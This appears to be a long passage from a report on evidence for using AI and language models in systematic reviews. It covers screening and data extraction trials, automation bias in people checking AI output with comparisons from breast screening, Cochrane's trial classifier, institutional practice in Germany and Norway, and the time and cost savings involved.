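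Some of the largest reported gains come from much more artificial tests. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a user study of TrialMind, an AI system for reviews. People using it had 71.4% higher screening recall, in relative terms, and took 44.2% less time. But the study had only two participants, who picked the ten most relevant citations from lists of 100. A reviewer in a real project has to judge every record and can keep as many as the criteria allow. TrialMind had also ranked some of the lists beforehand, so participants saw the AI's ranking of those citations before forming their own judgments.

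### The difficulty of keeping a human-only group

A live comparison also needs people willing to work without the tool. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* describes a randomised study of RobotReviewer, a machine-learning system that helps people judge how far flaws in a trial's design may have distorted its results. The researchers wanted to compare automated methods with fully manual work in two ongoing reviews, but neither project leader was interested when offered a manual option. So the study compared two ways of using RobotReviewer.

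That study predates the current language models. If review teams now find AI more useful, recruiting a human-only group may be even harder. CESAR's shared control group helps with this because researchers can compare several tools against the same human work.

A team can also do the same work twice. For a review of supplements in chronic kidney disease, Clark, McFarlane and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Systematic Review Automation Tools on Methodological Quality*, had two people carry out tasks manually and compared this with the same tasks done using automated tools. The team gets a human-only result and can still use the software in the review, but the duplication takes extra labour. If different people use each method, differences between the people can be mistaken for differences between the methods, so a fast, careful person in the manual group can hide a real benefit of the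 tool.

### Extraction trials under way

The protocol *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* describes a randomised trial. Cochrane requires double extraction for outcome data, so a good result would be stronger evidence than one against a single person working alone. As in the 2025 study, however, the AI assists a person, so the result won't necessarily apply to a model that works independently.

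*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for testing a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 randomly chosen trials in children's health in Canada. The study is a prospective comparison rather than a SWAR. A person will extract the data in one team, while a person in the other will prompt Claude to extract them. Both teams still need a second person to verify the data, and the study will test whether Claude can do the first person's reading.

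To keep the adjudicator blinded, the person who verifies Claude's data will remove remarks that could reveal that a model wrote the answers, for example a note that it has supplied the median age because the paper gave no mean. The researchers will also avoid counting some errors twice. Of the 70 fields for each trial, 26 depend on others, so someone who picks the wrong primary outcome and then copies that outcome's result correctly will be counted as making one error.

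The adjudicator will check only the fields on which the two teams disagree, so a wrong number that both teams enter will never count as an error. This is a serious gap for a decision about an AI second reviewer, because matching errors are the ones that two independent extractors would fail to notice. Checking a random sample of the agreed fields would give an estimate of how common these errors are.

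The protocol includes two further experiments. In one, Claude will repeat its data extraction for 25 of the trials after a week and after a month, using the same prompts, to see whether its answers change. This covers a longer period than CESAR's ten runs in a day. When two answers conflict, the researchers will not check which is right.

In the other experiment, the researchers will give Claude some of its own extractions, a mix of correct entries and known errors, and ask it to verify them against the papers. If it can't find the errors, they will tell it which entries to correct and try again. Success would support letting a model check its own work, but an AI checker has to find a person's errors. A model could do that well even if it repeats its own misreadings whenever it rereads a paper.

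## Experiments on whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Most proposals for using AI in a review keep a person in the process to catch its errors. How well this works depends on how people respond to the AI's answer. Researchers have tested this much more in medical imaging than in evidence synthesis, so the best evidence comes from studies of people reading scans.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by accepting a dose that the model took from the wrong column of a table. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no flag. A wrong "exclude" beside an abstract is a suggestion, but it works more like a missing flag because it gives the reviewer no reason to look closer.

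Screening makes errors of omission likely because eligible studies are so rare. In the earlier example of 5,000 records, the AI excluded 4,170, and only 5 of those were eligible. Someone rereading the exclusions would find one mistake in about 830 records and agree with the AI on all the others. But of the 830 records the AI kept, 735 were ineligible, so the reviewer gets constant practice at overruling wrong inclusions.

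The few wrong exclusions are also likely to be hard to recognise. Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026), in *AISysRev*, tried out a screening program on 137 papers about time pressure in software engineering. They judged 107 to be clear exclusions, which people and models both rejected accurately. Another seven were ambiguous but worth keeping. One of these was about hackathons, where programmers compete to build something quickly, and its abstract mentioned time pressure only in passing. The models often excluded it, and a tired reviewer might well agree. The program can show the models' decisions beside each abstract, but Huotala and colleagues have not yet compared how people screen with and without it.

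### What reviewers do when they can see the AI's answer

The most direct test would be to give reviewers AI output with known errors, withhold that output from a comparison group, and count how many errors each group let through. Such experiments are hard to find in evidence synthesis. Most available studies either use AI output with whatever errors it already contains or ask people how much they trust it.

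In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot of the first kind with LEADS, a language model they had trained for review work. Fourteen clinicians each screened records on ten topics in their own specialties and saw the model's ranking and reasons for half of them. Two researchers extracted data from trial reports with and without the model's output.

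| | Without AI output | With AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found in screening | 77% | 81% |
| Time per screening topic | 580 seconds | 449 seconds |
| Accuracy of extraction | 80% | 85% |
| Time per extraction task | 114 seconds | 83 seconds |

People did better and worked faster with the AI, but the task didn't test the main difficulty of screening, which is staying alert through hundreds of irrelevant abstracts. The clinicians had to choose 10 of 30 records for each topic, so inclusions were common. Participants said that the lowest AI scores helped them exclude records quickly. These quick exclusions account for the time saved, but they could also cause reviewers to miss an eligible study that the AI scored low.

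The extraction results are more informative about whether people check the model's work. When two annotators examined a sample of the model's own extractions, only 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results were right. If the model did about as well in the pilot, the two researchers must have corrected more than half of its errors to reach 85%. But a tool that is wrong a third of the time gives its users plenty of reasons to check, and they might check a more accurate one less carefully.

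Like the live comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, *ReviewPilot* (2026) doesn't show what share of the AI's errors people caught. People checked an AI system's extractions against the source papers and corrected three values, for example by restoring participant counts. Three corrections could mean that the system made few errors or that people noticed few.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (September 2026) studied CoSLR, a system that drafts much of a literature review but makes the user approve the search, select the papers and validate the report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 of them (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. High trust was less common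 among researchers (30%) than among the others (43.5%), but in such a small sample the difference could easily be due to chance.

Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to let unverified text stand. That may go too far, because someone can trust a report and still check it, and some participants asked for more manual checkpoints. The study contained no planted errors, and nobody completed a review. Its more useful point is that a user can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, so a logged approval is no evidence that the person read what they approved.

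In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers tested the reverse: whether a language model could catch errors in data that people had extracted. They altered about 60 entries from ten sources by changing dates, swapping columns and rows, and inserting irrelevant text. The model caught two. Newer models may do much better, but a team that wants an AI checker should run a similar test before relying on one.

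Review authors have a stake in their review and usually know the subject, which is some reason to expect them to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine experiments that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of work. Where such experts did show bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

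### Wrong suggestions and missing flags in medical imaging

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues badly misled radiologists, who were also experts doing their own kind of work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

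A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The table compares the two experiments by reader experience.

| Experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, AI hidden | Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, AI shown |
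|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, the most experienced readers were least swayed by the AI's mistakes. On the brain scans, the wrong marks did not change how often they rated a scan unremarkable, though each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. On the mammograms, even the most experienced readers gave the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience in screening abstracts may also offer some protection, but a team shouldn't rely on it.

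The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. They compare how readers performed with right and wrong suggestions, and the right suggestions may have helped them, so the fall does not measure a decline from unaided performance. The AI also gave wrong advice in 30% of cases, far more than a deployed system would, and no patient was at risk.

The most relevant experiment for screening concerns cancers that the AI failed to flag. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

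In the example with 5,000 records, the human and the AI together lose 0.65 of a study if their errors are independent. If seeing the AI's verdicts caused the same proportional drop here, the human would catch 48% of the AI's 5 misses instead of 87%, and the pair would lose about 2.6 studies. That is four times as many, though still no worse than the 3 that two people lose. If the AI missed 10 studies, the pair would lose about 5, so automation bias does the most damage when the AI is weaker than the team believes.

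### A randomised trial with two readers

Breast screening is the closest medical parallel to double review, because European guidelines recommend that two readers examine each mammogram, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. It also has a very large randomised trial, which evidence synthesis lacks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of this trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

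In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see what the software had detected. Sánchez reports a 44% reduction in reading workload, which suggests that the AI replaced one of two human readers for nearly nine in ten examinations.

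| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase them by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so an increase that large is unlikely. The help from the AI outweighed any automation bias.

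Reading mammograms is like screening abstracts in two respects. Both tasks involve long runs of negatives, with positives occurring at similar rates. The vitamin review included 4.8 studies per 1,000 records, and standard double reading in MASAI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. In both tasks, the second reader is there mainly to catch what the first one overlooks.

The comparison with MASAI is weaker in other respects. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by glancing at the marked spot, but a reviewer has to read the abstract to check a verdict on it. The software in MASAI always looked for the same disease, whereas a language model gets new criteria with every review, so its accuracy on the last review may not predict its accuracy on the next. Missed cancers often produce symptoms, so the trial could count errors that every reader had made, but no similar sign reveals a missed study.

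MASAI also had a person read every examination, so it isn't evidence for triage or for using AI as the sole reviewer. A review could copy its design by having one person screen the records that a model rates as unlikely to be eligible and two people screen the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this in a randomised trial.

### Dismissing the AI when it is right

People can also reject AI output that is correct. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, names both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", the rejection of information because it comes from an algorithm. In evidence synthesis, aversion is mostly a risk when AI is used as the checker. In the earlier example, dismissing three of ten correct flags doubled the number of studies lost.

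A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, suggests that people can gain little from an AI's good advice. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression and that some wrote poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

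Frequent false alarms give people a rational reason to ignore flags. An outside evaluation of a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals found that about 88% of its alerts were false. In the 5,000-record example, nearly 99% of the flags were false.

### Warnings and training

Telling people that the AI makes mistakes is the easiest remedy, but it may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a language model on six cases. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that some of the doctors received on three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully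 protect them, and because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the course helped at all.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A better-founded remedy is to have the reviewer commit to a decision before seeing the AI's, which keeps the two judgements independent. Some teams already do this. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, the two authors finished extracting their data before comparing it with the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

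Breast screening offers some support for this approach. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Examinations that the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading, but the AI was added to the two radiologists and did not replace either of them.

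The protection from answering first ends once the reviewer sees the AI's answer and can change their own. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms, saw the AI's assessment, and could then revise. Some changed a grade because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. This deference and people's tendency to defend an earlier decision are both reasons to lock the first answer and send disagreements to a different person.

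The reviewer also must not learn indirectly how the AI rated the records. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, proposes "human-first screening" for tools that a team doesn't yet trust, but lets the AI rank or label the records beforehand. A person who knows that the list runs from most to least promising will expect to find nothing in the last thousand records. An independent reviewer should get all the records in random order, without labels.

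Deciding first takes longer, because the person has to do the whole task, but it may also keep reviewers in practice. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other changes over those months could explain the drop.

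### Hiding which reviewer is the AI

Labelling two conflicting answers only A and B, without identifying the AI's, guards an adjudicator against both automation bias and aversion to AI. This is easy to do in data extraction, where both answers can use the same form.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the problem seems to be receiving confident advice at all, and knowing that it comes from an AI may protect against over-reliance less than one would hope. An adjudicator choosing between two answers is in a somewhat different position, because the disagreement itself is a warning.

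Hiding which reviewer is the AI may also fail in screening. In the example with 5,000 records, about 99% of the disputes are over records that only the AI included, so an adjudicator would soon guess which vote was the AI's. Real human reviewers wrongly include more records than that simplified example assumes, which would make the AI harder to identify.

### Asking for quoted passages

*GUEST* (2026), another set of guidelines, calls for a quotation or page reference with every value that an AI extracts. This makes checking faster, and the researchers using LEADS said its output helped them find the right place in a paper. Islam and colleagues go further and suggest making the user open the cited source before approving an important decision.

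When the model in the planted-error study wrongly approved altered entries, it cited page numbers as their source. For two pieces of inserted text, the page numbers were spurious. A reviewer who saw a page number and didn't check it would have been falsely reassured.

A model can quote an abstract accurately and still make the wrong decision. The models that Huotala and colleagues tested often included papers whose abstracts mentioned time pressure only as background, and quoted that mention as the reason. Wrong exclusions are even harder to check by reading quotations. If a model rejects a trial because the abstract doesn't say how patients were assigned to treatments, there is no passage to quote.

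### Planted errors and random audits

A team can measure how often its reviewer catches the AI's mistakes by planting some. It could take 20 studies it knows are eligible, mark them as excluded by the AI, and count how many the reviewer reinstates. If the reviewer reinstated 15, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 51% to 91%. A test of this size is imprecise, but it would reveal a reviewer who accepts every AI decision.

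The team would also need to know how many of the 20 the reviewer would have missed without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Screening allows only two answers, so some of those matches would be misses the reviewer would have made anyway. At the crowd trial's rate, a reviewer working alone would miss two or three of the 20.

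Planted errors also have to be about as hard to catch, and about as common, as real ones. Reviewers would too easily notice that the AI had excluded an eligible trial if the report was clear. Adding 20 errors to the 5 that the AI made would make errors five times as common, which could keep reviewers unusually alert. Experiments in imaging have a similar weakness, because they show readers more disease than usual. For instance, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*.

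Random audits avoid this problem because they use the AI's real exclusions. They can also uncover failures that nobody would notice by looking at one record at a time. The sepsis system missed two-thirds of cases in routine use, and Sánchez points out that clinicians could not judge its overall performance because they saw one patient at a time.

The difficulty is again that errors are rare. If a team using triage audited 200 of the 4,170 exclusions in the example, it would have only a 22% chance of drawing at least one of the 5 eligible studies. For a 95% chance, it would have to reread about 1,900 records, nearly half of the AI's exclusions. If the team audited 200 and found no eligible studies, it still couldn't rule out that the AI had missed about 60. Drawing more of the sample from records just below the AI's threshold would probably find errors sooner, but would be less likely to find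 eligible studies that the AI had rated very low.

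## Records of use, time and cost in working organisations

Some organisations already let software discard records without a person reading them. Cochrane does this with its classifier for randomised trials, and health institutes in Germany and Norway have adopted similar tools. Their documents show which decisions people have been willing to leave to software. There is less evidence on how much time and money this saves, and much of it comes from people who build the tools.

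### Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials

Review teams search CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of trials. To fill it, Cochrane regularly searches large databases and uses the classifier to triage the results. Thomas and colleagues report that in 2018 the classifier removed 185,039 of 449,480 records (41%) before anyone looked at them, and volunteers read the rest. If the classifier wrongly removes a trial, every team that searches CENTRAL can miss it, although most teams search other databases too.

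*Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials* describes an earlier version of the classifier, which excluded any record with an estimated probability below 10% of being a trial. For the current version, Thomas and colleagues based the threshold on the needs of Cochrane's search specialists, who asked for a sensitivity of at least 99% and ranked this above any saving in work. Thomas and colleagues took 49,025 older records, which other researchers had classified by reading the full papers, and sorted them by the classifier's score. They set the threshold at the score that kept 99% of the 1,587 trials, which discarded 58% of the records. This threshold is lenient, and only about one in 12 of the records it kept was a trial.

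Thomas and colleagues then tested the classifier on studies included in 4,296 Cochrane reviews. It kept 43,783 (99.5%) of the 44,007 studies whose records had enough text. Losing the other 224 would have affected 178 reviews, about 4% of the total. They did not examine whether any of those reviews would have reached a different conclusion.

A study counts as found in the 99.5% figure if the classifier kept at least one of its reports, which is more lenient than counting each report. The figure also excludes 14,276 studies whose records had a very short abstract or none. The classifier would have lost nearly a quarter of these, so Cochrane sends such records to people. The classifier was much more likely to lose older reports, and almost all of its training records were in English.

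The test may overstate the classifier's performance for another reason. Reviewers usually use a search filter to find trials. The filter is a set of terms that limits a database search to records worded like trials. The classifier also relies on wording. Trials with unusual wording were therefore less likely to be in the reviews on which Thomas and colleagues tested it.

Search filters also help to explain why Cochrane accepted the classifier. Filters already hide records from reviewers, and the one that Cochrane recommends finds 98.5% of trials. The classifier therefore had to match a filter that people trusted, rather than a second human reader. A team that already uses a filter will gain less from the classifier. *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* found that the classifier, as built into the review program Covidence, removed fewer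 records than the best filters in two major databases. Using both left fewer records to screen but slightly reduced sensitivity.

### Why study design was easier to delegate than eligibility

About 90% of Cochrane reviews aim to include only randomised trials, so thousands of reviews can reuse a judgement that a paper does not report one. This made it worthwhile to collect 280,620 labelled records for training. Whether a paper reports a randomised trial is also a question with a fairly definite answer. Cochrane's volunteers, voting together, found more than 99% of trials. In the crowd trial, where volunteers judged eligibility for a particular review, even a pair found only 97.5%.

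Authors who follow a widely used reporting guideline also help by identifying a randomised trial as such in the title, so the classifier can often recognise one from a few words. There is no equivalent guideline for stating that a paper belongs in a particular review, such as one on vitamins and Covid-19.

Each new review brings new criteria, so a team can rarely test a model on enough eligible studies to show that it meets Cochrane's standard. Even if the model missed none, the team would need about 300 eligible studies to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity was above 99%, and most reviews include far fewer. Thomas and colleagues could use 44,007 because their question stayed the same from one review to the next, and they note that few other study designs have such good data.

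### Practice in Germany and Norway

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses the benefits and harms of treatments. Its *General Methods Version 8.0* (2025) allows validated trial classifiers in the search, alongside search filters, but still requires two people to make every selection decision independently. IQWiG writes that using AI for selection "cannot be ruled out in the future", provided that each tool proves suitable by international standards. For now, a classifier can remove records before anyone reads them, but two people must screen all the rest.

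When time is short, IQWiG relaxes double selection among people and lets one person select the studies and a second person check the result. The second person is a human version of the checker, so the institute already accepts a weaker safeguard in exchange for speed.

Other teams keep double review after triage. *Centre‐based early education interventions for improving school readiness* used Cochrane's Screen4Me service on its 2020 and 2021 searches, and two reviewers then independently screened titles and abstracts.

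The Norwegian Institute of Public Health now requires its reviewers to use AI or machine learning except in rare circumstances, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues, 2025). The study examined 39 reviews that the institute took on between August 2020 and January 2023, of which 27 used such tools. Of those 27, 25 used software that ranked records so that people could read the most promising first, and 12 used classifiers. None used automated data extraction, and generative AI was not yet widely available.

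Ranking becomes triage when reviewers stop reading before the end of the list. The institute's support team expected them to stop at the "plateau", the point where new eligible studies no longer appear. Some read thousands more records after reaching it, so in those reviews the software changed the reading order without replacing any reviewers.

| Practice | What the software does | Who screens the remaining records | Arrangement |
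|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's trial register | Removes records unlikely to be trials | Volunteers | Triage |
| Review of early education | Removes records unlikely to be trials | Two reviewers | Triage |
| IQWiG | Removes records unlikely to be trials | Two people | Triage |
| Norwegian institute, stopping at the plateau | Ranks records, leaving the lowest unread | Reviewers | Triage |
| Norwegian institute, reading to the end | Ranks records | Reviewers | None of the four |

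Triage therefore has the longest record of routine use, even though a second reviewer offers more protection against a machine's wrong exclusions. One reason may be that triage can be added before the existing process, so a team can remove half the records and still report truthfully that two people screened the rest.

### What a second screener cost for each study found

The most useful economic comparison predates language models. *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* (Shemilt, Khan and colleagues, 2016) calculates what four ways of screening would have cost in a review of how medical students learn in British general practice. The reviewers had recorded the time they spent on 12,477 titles and abstracts and on the full texts that followed, and Shemilt and colleagues combined those times with the project's staff costs. All four methods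 had two people read the full texts.

| Screening of titles and abstracts | Eligible reports found, out of 169 | Total cost of selection (2013 prices) | Cost per extra report, compared with text mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with text mining | 161 | £37,860 | |
| One person | 168 | £53,018 | £2,165 |
| Two people, either can include | 169 | £73,272 | £4,427 |
| Two people, who settle disagreements first | 169 | £75,139 | £4,660 |

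The text-mining arrangement is triage with a single human reviewer. Software ranks the records and updates the ranking after every 25 decisions the reviewer makes. The reviewer stops after screening 36% of the records. Shemilt and colleagues chose the stopping point that kept 95% of the eligible reports. They could do this only because they already knew which reports were eligible, so a team in the middle of a review would have to guess where to stop.

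The published cost per extra report compares every arrangement with text mining, but judging the value of a second reviewer requires comparing two people with one. Even under the cheaper rule, which lets either reviewer include a report, the second person added £20,254 to the cost and found one more report. The published average of £4,427 per extra report is lower because it also counts the seven reports that the first person found at much lower cost.

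The cost was as high as £20,000 for one report because the first reviewer was unusually good, missing only one report in 169. If one person had missed 13% and the pair 3%, as in the crowd trial, the second person would have found about 17 more reports, at roughly £1,200 each. A team can't know beforehand how many reports its first reviewer will miss.

The price of a report also does not indicate its value. One person would have missed one report, and text mining would have missed eight others. None of the nine contributed to the review's in-depth quantitative or qualitative analyses, and Shemilt and colleagues concluded that losing them would have made a negligible difference. In another review, however, missing one trial could change the main result.

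Of the £20,254, £17,218 paid for the second person to read abstracts. An AI second reviewer would remove that expense, but not the cost of settling disagreements. In this review, the two people disagreed on 1,084 records, and settling each disagreement took an estimated five minutes. This spared them only 295 full texts, so it would have been cheaper to get and read every disputed paper.

Discussing disputes before obtaining the full papers could be more worthwhile when one reviewer is an AI. Shemilt and colleagues allowed four minutes to obtain a paper and five for each of two people to read it, 14 minutes in all. At those rates, and with these salaries, discussion covers its cost if it eliminates at least four in ten of the disputed papers. Nearly all the disputes in the 5,000-record example are false alarms, so a competent adjudicator should be able to dismiss far more than that.

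### The net saving on 5,000 records

A second person needs 83 hours to read 5,000 titles and abstracts at one minute per record, the speed that Shemilt and colleagues used. Giving the job to AI saves those 83 hours gross. The table subtracts the work that the AI creates, using the earlier example in which the human and the AI disagree on about 730 more records than two humans would. The allowances for setup, validation and audit are illustrative.

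| | Hours if a disagreement takes 1 minute | Hours if a disagreement takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's reading | 83 | 83 |
| Setup: one day to write and adjust the prompt | −8 | −8 |
| Validation: a second person reads 500 records | −8 | −8 |
| Settling 730 extra disagreements | −12 | −61 |
| Audit: rereading 200 excluded records | −3 | −3 |
| Net saving | 52 | 3 |

The time taken to settle a disagreement makes more difference than anything else in the table. A reviewer can reread an abstract and see that it concerns the wrong disease in one minute, while the estimate for a conversation between two people is five minutes. An adjudicator working alone through mostly obvious false alarms would probably need closer to one minute for each, but doubtful cases would take longer.

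The figure of 730 is probably too high, because two human reviewers also disagree over ineligible records. The human pair in Shemilt and colleagues' review disagreed on 9% of records, or about 430 in every 5,000. If using AI added only 400 disagreements and each took five minutes to resolve, the net saving would be about 30 hours.

A more selective AI would also save more time. The example assumes a specificity of 85%. At 95%, the AI would wrongly keep 245 records instead of 735, and the saving at five minutes per disagreement would rise from 3 hours to about 44. This improvement is worthwhile only if the AI doesn't achieve it by rejecting more eligible studies.

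Teams will be most tempted to skimp on validation. With 100 eligible studies among the 5,000 records, a sample of 500 would contain about ten. If the AI found all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 69%. Testing it on 50 eligible studies would require reading about 2,500 records twice, which takes 42 hours, half the gross saving. Thorough validation on a single review therefore uses up much of the time the AI saves, unless the team can reuse the prompt.

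Setup, validation and audit take about as long for a small review as for a large one. On these assumptions, the AI begins to save time at about 1,400 records if each disagreement takes one minute to resolve, and at about 4,400 if each takes five. A living review can spread the initial work over many updates, as Cochrane spread the cost of its classifier over thousands of reviews.

Some of the staff time an organisation spends on AI tools does not appear in the records of any single review. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* describes a seven-person machine-learning team at the Norwegian institute, in a division of 50 to 60 people that typically produced 35 to 50 evidence syntheses a year. If each team member spent one day a week on the tools and the division completed 40 syntheses a year, the team would spend about 60 hours per synthesis. That exceeds the more favourable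 saving in the table, though the team worked on much besides screening.

A team also has to repeat at least some of the testing when it changes tools or when its supplier updates a language model. A report from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health lists Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of research papers, among the tools that the institute evaluated and adopted between December 2020 and June 2021. The later study by Rose and colleagues lists OpenAlex instead.

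### Whether the whole review finishes sooner

People who argue for automation often cite estimates that a systematic review takes about 67 weeks and costs $141,194. Both estimates predate today's language models. The duration is close to the 15 months that Rose and colleagues call typical, but at their own institute, completed reviews done without AI took about 28 weeks on average from commission to approval for delivery. The averages below cover completed reviews only.

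| | No AI (12 reviews) | AI used as the support team recommended (19 reviews) | AI used in other ways (5 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 291 | 667 | 1,158 |
| Weeks | 28.2 | 27.6 | 36.2 |

These weeks aren't directly comparable with the older figure, because they are counted only to a point before publication. At the average London staff cost that Shemilt and colleagues used, about £70 an hour, 667 hours would cost about £47,000. That is only a rough guide to scale, since it applies British costs from 2013 to Norwegian work from the 2020s. The hours also vary a great deal between reviews. Selecting studies for the medical education review took more than 1,000 hours, longer than the average Norwegian review took in total.

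The table cannot establish that AI more than doubled the work, because nobody assigned the tools at random. Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews without AI were simpler, more urgent or less rigorous. After statistical adjustment, reviews that used AI as recommended took 3.7 times as many hours as those without it (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 38). When Rose and colleagues compared any use of AI with none, the estimate was 35% fewer hours with AI, even though most of the AI reviews were the same in both comparisons. The adjusted difference in weeks was small and equally uncertain. They had hoped for about 100 reviews, and the 39 they had were too few to show whether AI increased or reduced the time reviews took.

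Replacing one of two screeners with AI is likely to affect the finishing date less than the hours worked, because two screeners usually work at the same time. The remaining screener still has 5,000 records to read, so screening ends no earlier unless the replaced screener was the slower of the two. The organisation saves 83 hours of staff time, less the deductions, and can use it to start another review. Triage is different because it shortens the list for every remaining screener.

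Screening is also only one stage of a review. The favourable net saving of 52 hours is about 8% of the 667 hours that an average Norwegian review with recommended AI use required. Those 667 hours were spread over nearly 28 weeks, or about 24 hours a week for the whole team. At that pace, saving 52 hours would finish the review about two weeks sooner if nothing else delayed it. But reviews also wait for papers, peer reviewers and colleagues with other duties, and faster screening does not shorten those waits.

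AI assistance with extraction could add to the saving. The live comparison with Claude measured a median saving of 41 minutes per study, which would have come on top of any saving in the Norwegian figures, since none of those reviews automated extraction.

### Savings claimed and savings measured

Most published savings are for a single stage of a review. Rose and colleagues cite a 2015 review that put the time saved in screening at 40 to 70%, and a 2021 estimate of 60 to 90% from their own institute. Even if these percentages are accurate, the saving across a whole review can be small. If two people each read the same 5,000 records at a minute per record, screening takes 167 hours of staff time. A 60% cut would save 100 hours, which is 15% of a 667-hour review.

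It also matters who produced these figures. Thomas and colleagues built the classifier they evaluated and report that early pilots of Screen4Me cut screening work by 40 to 70%. James Thomas, who led that work, also co-authored the cost comparison by Shemilt and colleagues and helped create EPPI-Reviewer, whose ranking function the Norwegian institute uses. These connections don't invalidate the figures. Shemilt and colleagues published enough detail for anyone to recalculate the cost of a second screener, including the comparison their own ratios left out.

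Companies that sell review software and companies that buy reviews both have an interest in the results. In *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues (2025) collected 25 studies that measured efficiency when reviewers used automated tools. The team worked for the drug company Roche and for Cytel, which provides research services to the industry. Their search covered journal articles up to November 2023 and presentations at a conference on health economics. Such a collection probably overstates the typical saving, because a company has little reason to present a trial in which a tool saved no time. Elicit's figures for its own product measure accuracy, not how many hours a customer will save.

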